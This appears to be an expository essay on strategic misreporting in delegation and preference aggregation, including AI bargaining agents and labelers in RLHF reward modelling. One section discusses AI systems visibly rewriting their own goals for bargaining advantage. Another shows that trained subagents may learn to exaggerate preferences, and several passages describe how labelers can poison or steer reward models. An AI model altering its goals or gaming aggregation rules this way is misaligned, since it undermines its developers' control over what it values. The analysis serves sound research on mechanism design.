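When AI agents bargain for people, the system's designer can limit the damage by computing the disagreement point from the people's own preferences. In Segendorff's example, this choice accounts for the difference between 1.327 and 1.223.

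When a majority can decide, an enthusiastic delegate can be a better choice than a reluctant one. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) models many districts whose delegates vote on a public project. A coalition just large enough to pass a proposal decides whether to go ahead, and it can tax the districts it leaves out. The coalition consists of the delegates who like the project most, because they need the least compensation. An enthusiastic delegate is therefore more likely to be in the coalition, but pays more as a member.

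The required majority determines which effect is stronger. Close to unanimity, almost everyone is in the coalition and there are few outsiders to tax, so districts send reluctant delegates. When a small majority is enough, being left out is expensive, so districts send enthusiastic ones. Harstad shows that unanimity would select the right projects if districts represented themselves. With strategic delegation, unanimity blocks too many projects, and a lower threshold can make the two distortions cancel out. He finds the pattern arguably consistent with the European Union, where the Council usually needs unanimity or a large majority and has a reputation for defending the status quo more than the Parliament does.

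Harstad also considers delegates who make decisions at home. A biased delegate makes bad domestic decisions, so districts choose less biased ones. By the same logic, people would have little reason to limit how much they bias an AI agent that only negotiates, but they would be more careful with one that also manages their calendar and spends their money according to the same preferences.

### Preferences that spread because they win

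Reshaping can also happen without anyone choosing it, if people or programs with certain preferences do better and others copy them. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why unbiased preferences tend to lose out. Let Π(x, y) be a player's real payoff when she does x and her opponent does y, and let τ measure how far her preferences depart from that payoff. A small increase in τ changes her payoff at the rate

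(∂Π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dτ).

At τ = 0 the first term is zero, because an unbiased player is already choosing the best x. The second term is the effect of the opponent's response, and it usually isn't zero. A slight bias in the right direction therefore barely lowers the player's payoff through their own choice of x, and it improves the opponent's response. The companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), proves that some degree of bias raises a player's payoff in almost every game and for almost every type of bias, so evolution that favors higher payoffs will not remove it.

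The winning bias can be kindness or spite, depending on the game. In one example from Heifetz and colleagues, a player's payoff is (a − by − x)x, where x is her effort and y is her opponent's. The opponent's effort helps her when b is negative and hurts her when b is positive. Over time, the population comes to give other people's payoffs a weight of −b/(2 + b). If b is −0.4, the weight is 0.25, and two such players each earn about 2.4 percent more than two selfish ones. If b is 0.2, the weight is about −0.09, which is mild spite, and both earn slightly less than selfish players would.

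In bargaining, the bias is more often toughness. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) describes a class of bargaining procedures under which a population ends up moderately tough, because opponents who see the toughness adjust to it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) studies the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Selection eliminates toughness in this game unless the proposer directly observes that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers. In another game, where both players make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost everything there is to share.

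Heifetz and colleagues note that selection can work through education or imitation as well as reproduction. A company that kept retraining its negotiating agents to imitate the ones that won the best deals would be selecting by imitation, and it might produce tough agents without intending to. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews some in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, and others in which delegating made them more selfish or led them to cheat.

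### AI systems that rewrite their own goals

Miller and colleagues apply these ideas to AI systems that can edit themselves. Two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one of them visibly acquires an enormous dislike of getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both acquire the same dislike, neither gets anything. An agent therefore has to guess whether its opponent will make the same change, and it has an advantage if it is the first to make a visible and irreversible change.

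Goals can also drift through a series of changes that each look sensible. In another of their examples, one AI system wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. To cement an alliance, each changes its goals to give half the weight to each product. They then meet a more powerful system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their current goals, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation would make up for having no paperclips. The first system has voluntarily accepted both changes and now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

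It could have protected itself by making the first change on condition that it would never accept a later one that conflicted with its original goals. But its partner needs to know that the new liking for thumbtacks won't be revised either. The more future changes depend on the original goals, the less the alliance may be worth to the partner.

Miller and colleagues expect the pressure to change goals to depend on competition. A system far stronger than everyone around it has no reason to alter its goals to please or frighten others. Among many equally capable systems struggling to survive, they argue, each might give up nearly all its original goals for ones that make others treat it well. This argument is theoretical and requires agents that can edit their own goals and prove they have done so. Owners can already edit the goals of today's agents, so the $100 case is more immediate than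 the paperclip case.

### The penalty on altruism

People also have preferences about whether other people get what they want, and a rule that adds up utilities can then penalize generosity. Demski illustrates this with five siblings. Four of them give each other sibling's utility a weight of 0.1, while the fifth, Primus, gives each of the others 0.2. If p stands for how well Primus's personal wishes fare and sᵢ for those of sibling i, then

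U(Primus) = p + 0.2 × (the sum of the other four utilities)

U(i) = sᵢ + 0.1 × (the sum of the other four utilities).

Each utility appears in the definition of the others, so the five equations have to be solved together. The five utilities sum to about 1.77p + 1.94(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄). Primus's wishes count for less than anyone else's because his concern for the others gives their wishes extra weight, and his wishes get no matching extra weight from them.

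The penalty grows if the system first puts everyone on a 0-to-1 scale, since concern for others then takes up room on Primus's scale. The table assumes that each sibling's wishes can be met or ignored independently of the rest:

| Weight Primus gives each sibling | His share of the total, unscaled | His share of the total, 0-to-1 scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
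| 0.2 | 18.6% | 16.6% |

A selfish Primus would get the most weight, and even the generous Primus has a reason to become selfish. His utility function, including his altruism, gives his own wishes 3.5 times the weight of each sibling's. If he stopped caring about the others, the unscaled total would favor him by 1.57 to 1.43, which is closer to what he wants than the 1.77 to 1.94 he would get by staying generous.

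Demski considers letting people's concern cover only the personal wishes of others, so that one person's concern doesn't feed back into another's. Every sibling then gives Primus's wishes the same weight as anyone else's. But in the sum, his wishes still get a weight of 1.4 and each of the others' get 1.5, because only he contributes extra concern. The designers could remove the penalty completely by counting only personal wishes. A parent's wish for a child to do well would then count for nothing, and the designers would have to decide which wishes are personal.

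One reader of Demski's essay replied that the penalty is correct. If Primus cares about his siblings, the group partly satisfies him by helping them, so it has less need to attend to his other wishes. This is persuasive if Primus doesn't choose whether to be generous. But Demski was thinking of an agent that starts out selfish and chooses whether to start caring about others, and a rule that takes influence away from agents who do will discourage that choice. Both points can be true, because the reply is about how the group should treat the preferences people already have, while Demski's objection is about which preferences they will come to have.

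A similar problem arises when a coalition grows one member at a time. If each newcomer's utility function is averaged half and half with the coalition's, then once there are five members, the last to join has half of the weight, the fourth a quarter, the third an eighth, and the two founders a sixteenth each, so everyone wants to join last. Recomputing an equal average whenever someone joins gives each of the five a fifth. But if the fifth member already cared about the other four, so that half of its utility function was their average, its original goals would get only a tenth of the weight and theirs 22.5 percent each. Its original goals would have gotten more weight if it had started caring about the others only after joining.

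The same reader also suggested aggregating idealized values, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. These should stay mostly the same no matter when someone joins or what attitude they adopt to gain an advantage. If so, Ben's month of reading would gain him nothing. But designers can estimate idealized values only from people as they are now, and people who know the method can cultivate whatever it treats as deep conviction. Demski adds that human values may themselves be partly the result of bargaining over evolutionary history, in which case there are no original values unaffected by bargaining for idealization to recover.

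### Whether the parts of a mind have strategic interests

Sometimes the parties to a decision are the moral theories that one person finds plausible. In a moral parliament, a model of how to act under moral uncertainty, each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose a person finds two theories equally probable, and they disagree about her diet and about her giving to charity. The diet decision is worth 2 units of value under the first theory and 1 under the second, while the charity decision is worth 1 under the first and 2 under the second. If a coin toss settles each decision, each theory gets 1.5 units on average. If the delegates agree to follow the first theory on diet and the second on charity, each theory gets 2.

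Suppose the first theory's delegate claims to put 1.5 on each decision. With the coin tosses as the disagreement point, the product rule gives this theory the diet decision and a one-in-eight chance of deciding on charity. Measured by each theory's true weights, the first theory's value rises to 2.125 and the other's falls to 1.75. But the delegate can misreport only if the person allows it. She supplied the 2 and the 1 herself, and a theory doesn't gain or lose anything when she acts on it. She can keep the vote trading, which is the attraction of the model, without letting the delegates misstate their theories.

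People can still bring in real strategic interests. Someone who dislikes giving to charity may describe the theories in a way that excuses her from it. Advocates may also reshape a theory by developing a version with higher stakes, because they know that readers give more weight to theories when more is at stake.

Whether the subagents of an AI system exaggerate their preferences depends on how the developers built them. If the developers write down each subagent's utility function and another program reads it directly, the subagents have no opportunity to exaggerate. If they train each subagent to produce its own reports and reward it when the final decision suits its goal, training will favor exaggeration wherever the aggregation rule rewards it, even if the subagent has nothing resembling a wish to deceive. Rewarding all the subagents for the same overall result removes that pressure,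 but the developers then need another way to decide how much each goal should count.

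## Strategic feedback in the training of AI models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labelers compare pairs of a language model's answers. Developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to score well on the reward model.

### Where a scale comes in

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, a labeler prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

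1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95 percent. The developers choose the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the last step, in which the developers maximize the average score of the model's answers minus a penalty for differing from the original model.

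Labelers don't report utilities, but the formula still puts their preferences on a utility scale. Its unit is the difference in utility at which a labeler chooses the better answer 73 percent of the time. Developers who fit a separate reward model to each labeler and add up the scores assume that this unit is worth the same for everyone. The standard method is to pool all the comparisons and fit a single reward model, which results in a different scale.

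Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, if labelers compare every pair of answers equally often and there is unlimited data. In an election, Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. Pooling therefore in effect replaces a labeler's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that labeler's ranking. An answer that someone likes better than 90 percent of the others counts for about 0.9, whether they love it or find it only slightly better than the rest.

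In the office, honest comparisons give 4 points to policy A, 3 to B and 2 to C. If Ben pretends to like B better than C, A and B tie at 4. Adding options can also change the result. With two more versions of B that everyone likes slightly less than the original, honest comparisons give B 9 points and A only 8. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that near-duplicates may be common when the options are chatbot answers. The model being trained often generates those answers, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce help determine how everyone's preferences are scored.

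Borda counts also share a weakness with variance normalization. Every full ranking hands out the same set of points, so a person can push a rival down only by moving something else up. Take the earlier group of 100, in which 48 people like A best, 47 like B best, and 95 consider Z the worst option:

| Reports | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 145.5 | 144.5 | 10 |
| Both large groups rank their rival last | 98.5 | 96.5 | 105 |

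Z wins again, although almost everyone hates it.

Honest labels can also lead to a bad result, because percentiles don't measure how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This hurts the minority much more than it helps the majority. A low-income student could win more attention for the grant by ranking popular rival content last, and this lie might improve the overall result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labelers always pick the answer they prefer, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can reliably rank answers by average utility.

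"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" suggests estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where labelers disagree. In its tests, differences between answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores in data on helpfulness and 77 percent in data on harmlessness, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed. A wide range is a useful sign of disagreement, but it looks the same whether the disagreement is sincere or strategic. Ranking answers by the bottom of their estimated range cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 25 to 13 percent, but it could also let a small group block an answer by claiming to hate it.

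### Inventing a dislike

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who keep each labeler's data separate. In its simplest example, every answer has two features, and a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of them. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The developers estimate both labelers' weights and choose the answer with the higher total utility.

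| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, reporting weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The lie changes the choice from a to b. Labeler 1's return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. Labeler 1 invented a dislike of the second feature, which they don't care about, and didn't exaggerate their liking for the first.

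The lie would be hard to spot in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labeler 1 picks b over a in about 56 percent of comparisons when honest and 68 percent when using the false weights. Any rate above 62 percent would change the outcome.

Protecting the worst-off labeler, as MaxMin-RLHF does, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Answer a then gives each labeler 1/2, while answer b would give labeler 2 only 3/8, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 tells the same lie as before, answer a appears to give labeler 1 nothing, and the method switches to b.

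A single liar can also do much more damage. Suppose there are 11 labelers, and the developers cap the overall size of each labeler's weights at 1. Ten of them care only about the first feature and give it a weight of 0.1. Answer a is worth about 0.1 to each of them, or about 1 in total. The eleventh cares only about the second feature, and answer b has just enough of it to be worth 0.01 to that labeler. Answer b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with the maximum weight of 1, the reported total for b comes out slightly above the total for a. Choosing b then reduces the group's true total from about 1 to about 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh labeler.

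Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make the outcome arbitrarily close to worthless. Their example relies on ten people whose combined preferences are no stronger than the strongest single report the cap allows. If each of them cared ten times as much, the lie would fail. The proof is a reason to set the cap carefully, but it doesn't show that one labeler could usually do this much harm.

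### The cost of insisting on honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total utility. They derive this from Gibbard's theorems by treating the training method as a voting rule.

Suppose there is one prompt with many possible answers. Each labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof vote on the answers. If it doesn't use chance, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities:

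- **One labeler is a dictator.** Suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favorite last, and their own favorite is the dictator's second choice. The method picks the dictator's favorite, for a total of about 1, when the other answer would have given about k.
- **Only two answers can ever win.** Suppose everyone has the same favorite, which is not one of the two, and considers both of those nearly worthless. The total is then close to 0.

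For methods that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a case where every labeler has a different favorite but the same second choice. Random dictatorship ignores this compromise, so the total is again about 1 instead of k. Gibbard's duple schemes, which allow only two outcomes each, can't fix this. When there are enough answers, such schemes almost never select some of them, and the shared second choice may be one of those.

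This part of the proof treats all of Gibbard's unilateral schemes as dictatorships, but some are not. For example, a method could pick a labeler at random and toss a coin between that person's top two answers. Nobody could gain by lying, and the shared second choice would win half the time. For methods that use only rankings, the proof can be repaired with an example in which each labeler has many private favorites, all worth nearly 1, and the shared answer comes just below them. For any strategyproof method of this kind, some version of the example leaves the shared answer with almost no chance of winning.

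The bound is one third for three labelers and 0.1% for a thousand. Reaching it with a thousand labelers requires that they agree on nothing except an answer that is no one's favorite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that one strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the best possible total on four datasets of real human choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own bound by restricting the problem and using medians.

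### Exaggeration in pooled training

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study pooled training when labelers choose somewhat randomly, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the finished model faces the same mix of questions as the labelers did, then on average it benefits or harms each person exactly as much as a simpler procedure that draws a labeler at random for each question and copies that labeler's choice.

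A labeler's influence therefore depends on how consistently they choose. If Ada picks the answer she prefers 60 percent of the time, copying her is only slightly better for her than tossing a coin. She can gain influence by choosing as if her preferences were stronger:

| Factor by which Ada overstates her preferences | Chance that she picks the answer she prefers | Her influence as a share of the maximum |
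|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 38% |
| 5 | 88% | 77% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% |

Every increase helps her, whatever the other labelers do. There is no best report, because a larger factor is always slightly better.

Most people would call Ada honest if she always picks the answer she prefers, but in this model she is exaggerating as much as possible. She would count as honest only if her choices varied in proportion to her doubts. A labeler could therefore follow the best strategy just by being decisive, without any intention to deceive.

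In the limit where all labelers always pick the answer they prefer, exaggeration adds nothing, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training becomes strategyproof. They also show that if every labeler picks their preferred answer at least 95 percent of the time on every question, the trained model's effects differ from those in the limit by at most about 5 percent of the average difference between two answers. Even one question that leaves labelers nearly indifferent weakens this guarantee. A drawback of the limit is that labelers' choices carry no information about how strongly they prefer an answer.

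This result differs from the one about Borda counts, under which Ben could gain by lying even though everyone was decisive, because the two analyses make different assumptions about how developers use the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that developers look for the single highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model keeps choosing between pairs of answers, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In the second case, Ben's lie about B and C hurts him, because the choice between B and C comes up as often as the choice between A and B, and his false labels make the model pick C less often.

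Actual training falls between the two. A weaker penalty for straying from the original model makes the trained model concentrate more on the highest-scoring answers and makes lies like Ben's more useful.

### Misleading demonstrations

People can also train an AI system by showing it what to do. Fickinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that imitating the average demonstration succeeds when the demonstrators want the same thing and differ only randomly. It is much less reliable when they want different things.

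Suppose the three colleagues show the assistant how long to spend checking a travel booking. Ada spends 2 minutes, Chloe 4 and Ben 9, so the assistant learns to spend 5. Ben would like it to spend 9. With N demonstrators, he can get his way with a demonstration equal to

N × (his target) − (the sum of the others' demonstrations),

which is 3 × 9 − 6 = 21 minutes. If Ada sees this coming, she can skip the check altogether, but that only brings the average down to 8.3. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same trick with ratings. Two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By giving it 0 instead, the third person moves the average from 5 to 4.

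Real tasks involve many features at once, and the formula may give a demonstration that nobody could perform. Fickinger and colleagues therefore search for the feasible behavior closest to it. Their algorithm is fast because they write this search as a least-squares problem with linear constraints. In their simulated world, the best false demonstration differed from what the person would have done alone, and it changed with the other person's demonstration.

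They see a similar pattern in Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that pranksters trained in less than a day to make racist remarks. The pranksters used extreme inputs, like Ben's 21 minutes, and sent many of them. A limit on messages per user would address only the number of inputs. Making people worse off for giving false demonstrations would discourage extreme inputs.

### A setting where honesty is the best policy

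In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion about a model that its developers keep retraining on its own outputs. In each round, the Owner, who represents the developers, selects outputs to train the next model. The Public then selects among the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and the selected outputs join the training data. Both sides select according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Falahati and colleagues prove that neither side can do better by acting on false preferences, whatever the other does.

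Their setting differs from the others in that there are only two parties, the Owner always moves first, the retraining never ends, and each party cares only about the outputs that survive in the long run. Under these assumptions, the surviving outputs are always among the Owner's favorites. If the Public shares any of those favorites, only the shared ones survive. Otherwise, the survivors are whichever of the Owner's favorites the Public likes best.

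Neither side gains by lying, because the Owner already gets its best result and no report from the Public can bring back an output that the Owner likes less. In terms of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the Owner is a dictator and the Public breaks ties. The result is consistent with the theorem, and it gives no reason to expect honesty from a thousand labelers with equal standing.

Changing the assumptions can restore the incentive to lie. If the retraining stopped after a few rounds, a side that exaggerated its preferences would have moved the outputs further toward its favorites. The result also depends on the Owner's complete control. If both sides chose from large pools and their selections carried over equally from round to round, the outputs with the highest sum of the two sides' rewards would survive, and either side could tilt that sum by exaggerating. Falahati and colleagues tested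 where the process converges, using simulations and an experiment with the language model GPT-2, but their simulated parties never lied.

### Do labelers have the motive and the knowledge?

Most of these results assume that labelers care how the finished model behaves. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited labelers through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. These labelers may never use the model, and each one's labels are a tiny part of the data. They probably have stronger reasons to work quickly and to satisfy whoever checks their answers. Trying to satisfy the checker can lead to a different kind of false report. For example, a labeler may pick a polite answer because they expect the checker to favor it, even though they think the blunt one is better.

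Other people have clearer motives to influence the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may be strategic or ideologically motivated as well as inattentive, and that a platform's contracts affect who does the labeling. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that some labelers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favor. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are affected by the results, as the students in the admissions example are. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats combining conflicting preferences as a problem of incentives as well as optimization.

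How much a labeler needs to know depends on the lie. Exaggerating in pooled training requires no information about the other labelers, because always picking the preferred answer works whatever they choose. Ranking a rival last helps only if the labeler knows which answers are close. Ben needed the sum of his colleagues' demonstrations to arrive at 21 minutes. The labeler who ruined the result for ten others had to know what they all wanted and which feature none of them cared about. A labeler who sees only two answers at a time, and none of the others' choices, would struggle to work that out.

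Conitzer and colleagues agree that ignorance may weaken the incentive to lie but warn against counting on it, just as security experts warn against relying on secrecy to protect a computer system. Labelers can talk to each other, and some comparison data is public, including the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. An organized group could study such data, agree on a target and supply enough labels to influence the model.

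Labelers can also be wrong about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their stated preferences. Someone who assumes the trained agent will act perfectly may prefer a route that is dangerous for an agent that makes mistakes. Developers who see only the comparisons can't easily distinguish such an error from a lie. The same false belief could lead a strategic labeler to choose a lie that backfires.

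## Choosing rules under which honest reports are best

Designers can choose a rule under which people can gain little or nothing by lying. Because of the impossibility theorems, every such rule has a drawback. Some rules work only for preferences of a particular shape, and some ignore compromises. Others charge people money or require them to have something at stake when they report.

### Taking the median

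When the three colleagues showed the assistant how long to check a travel booking, Ada spent 2 minutes, Chloe 4 and Ben 9. Ben could raise the average to 9 by spending 21 minutes. If the assistant learns the median instead, it spends 4 minutes, even if Ben spends 21. He could move the median only by spending less than 4 minutes, which would take it further from the 9 he wants. Ada could move it only by spending more than 4, which would take it further from the 2 she wants. Chloe already has her ideal.

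This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose Ben instead thinks a check should take either 9 minutes or hardly any time, so he prefers 2 minutes to 4. He can then skip the check in his demonstration, and the median falls to 2.

Designers can also add fixed reports of their own before anyone else reports, and take the median of all the reports. Two extra reports of 5 minutes give 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9, so the assistant spends 5 minutes. It departs from this default only if all three colleagues want a longer check or all want a shorter one. With two extra reports of 30 minutes, the assistant follows the longest demonstration, which might suit an office that worries about wrong bookings. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, for single-peaked preferences, these are the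 only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and use only people's ideal points.

A median depends on how many people are on each side, regardless of how much they care. If each minute away from the ideal matters equally to every colleague, the median gives the lowest total loss, 7 compared with 8 for the average. If each minute matters five times as much to Ben, the total loss is 27 at the median and only 12 at his ideal of 9 minutes. Among the three policies for the assistant, the median favorite is A, which happens to have the highest total, but A would still be the median if Ada and Chloe were almost indifferent.

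### A median for reward models

Answers from a language model differ in many ways at once, so a single line can't represent them. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes a separate median for each feature of an answer. They assume that a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The developers estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons.
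2. Around each estimate they draw a confidence set, which contains all the weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well.
3. They pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a collection of medians.
4. They score each possible model by whichever of these medians is least favorable to it, and choose the model with the highest score.

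The last step makes the method "pessimistic". It stops the developers from choosing a model that looks good only because of an estimation error.

Reporting honestly is close to a labeler's best strategy if the average features that models can achieve form a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. The developers can then raise or lower one feature without limiting what they can do with the others. With accurate estimates, the winning model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. For an odd number of labelers, this is a majority vote on the direction of each feature. Only the sign of the median matters, so someone who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, and a negative report could only hurt them.

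Real answers often involve trade-offs, since a more thorough answer is usually longer. The box assumption then fails, and labelers can again benefit from lying. Take the earlier choice between answer a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and answer b, with features (3/4, 0). Suppose three labelers have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so a wins by 0.5 to 0.45. But the labeler with weights (1, 0.4) slightly prefers b. By reporting (1, 0), this labeler lowers the second median to 0.2, and b wins by 0.45 to 0.4. The labeler gains 0.05 from the lie, while the group's total falls by 0.25.

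Even when the assumption holds, estimates from a limited number of comparisons contain errors. An error can flip the sign of a small weight, which may give a labeler a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the gain from lying is at most proportional to

κ√(d/n),

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when the comparisons test some features poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Labelers can't influence κ, because the developers decide which answers to show them. But the comparisons have to cover everything a model might do, since a liar could steer training toward any model, including very bad ones.

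If labelers are honest, the loss of average welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where k is the number of labelers and the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. The second term comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers unless each of them does more work. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when n = k³, which means a million comparisons each from 100 labelers. The actual loss may be far below this limit, but a realistic project will be a long way from the conditions that guarantee a small one. In a dataset of chatbot answers that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people made 57 comparisons on average.

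The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean. The proof assumes the two will be close when there are many labelers, which is true if weights are spread symmetrically but not if a minority has strong views. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are, so the algorithm suppresses a feature that labelers on average want.

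### Drawing a person at random, and voting question by question

Random dictatorship needs no assumption about features or the shape of preferences. In the office, it gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, for an expected total of 1.67, compared with 2.0 for A. The office also has to accept the result of a single draw.

A system that answers many questions can draw a new person for each one. On average, this benefits everyone exactly as much as a single draw, but no one person's views determine everything the system does. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat this as one of a larger family of rules. For each question with two options, designers may use any voting rule under which an extra vote for an option never hurts it and an option with unanimous support wins. Simple majority and a two-thirds requirement for departing from a default both qualify.

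All these rules are strategyproof if a person's benefit is the sum of separate benefits from each question. A false vote on one question can then only worsen that question's result for the voter, and doesn't affect the other results. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes people can have any preferences, including ones that link the questions. For example, Ben might want the assistant to ask permission for both travel and office supplies or for neither, because he finds a mixture confusing. His best vote on travel would then depend on the result for supplies.

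The choice between a majority vote and a random draw depends on how designers want to treat minorities. Suppose 60 people prefer one option, 40 prefer the other, and all care equally. A majority vote gives the largest possible improvement over a coin toss, while following the preference of a randomly drawn person gives only a fifth of that improvement. But someone who is in the minority on every question never gets their way under majority voting, whereas under the random draw they get it in proportion to the size of their group.

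Copying a random person for each question seems to require a separate model for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can provide the same expected benefits. They summarize a model by its impact, which for each feature is the average over all questions of

(feature of option 1 − feature of option 2) × (chance of picking option 1 − 1/2).

If people's utilities are weighted sums of the features, each person's gain over a coin toss is the same weighted sum of the model's impact. Each person therefore gains the same amount from two models with equal impacts, even if the models answer some questions differently. The impact of the random draw is the average of the impacts each person would consider ideal. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so this average is achievable, at least as a limit.

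With one question and three people, two of whom prefer the first option, the model should pick that option two thirds of the time. It does so if it scores that option 0.69 higher than the other. If everyone agreed on every question, the model would have to be completely certain, which would take infinitely large differences in score, so the developers could only come close. The guarantee also covers only the features in the analysis, so honest reporting may not be best for people who care about something those features leave out.

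The designers must set each person's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports. Participants don't need to know these chances, because honesty is best whatever they are.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the cost of an equal-chance draw on four sets of real choices. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question:

| Choices about | Average majority margin | Share of the best total lost |
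|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a donor kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is greater where people disagree more. The figures are rough, since the food data come from only 19 people. The preferences fitted to the trolley problem data predicted just 60 percent of the choices held back for testing, so some of the apparent disagreement there may be noise. When people chose consistently, benefits varied less from person to person under the random draw than under the other methods tested. In the chatbot data, though, the random draw still left some people worse off than coin tosses would have.

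In theory the loss has no such limits. Suppose nine people prefer one option by 1 unit each and a tenth prefers the other by 10 units. The random draw picks the nine people's option 90 percent of the time, which is worse for the group as a whole than a coin toss. Designers might protect the tenth person by using Wojtowicz and colleagues' method for guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit. But that method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

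### Lotteries that use strength of preference

When a group must choose one of three options, a lottery can reflect how much people like their second choice. In the quadratic lottery described earlier, the system picks one person at random and uses that person's score for their middle option to set the odds. In the office example, this gives A a 42 percent chance, B 37 percent and C 22 percent. The compromise now has a substantial chance, but so does the policy with the lowest total score.

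Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen compare such rules by their approximation ratio, the share of the highest possible total that a rule achieves in the worst case. They measure utilities on 0-to-1 scales. The table gives their ratios for three options and a large group, next to each rule's expected total in the office, where the best possible total is 2.0:

| Strategyproof rule | Expected total in the office | Worst-case share of the best total |
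|---|---|---|
| Pick any option at random | 1.60 | 0.33 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote between two random options | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| Random dictatorship (49%) or a coin toss between one person's top two (51%) | 1.70 | 0.61 |
| Quadratic lottery | 1.71 | 0.62 |
| Quadratic lottery (71%) or random dictatorship (29%) | 1.70 | 0.66 |

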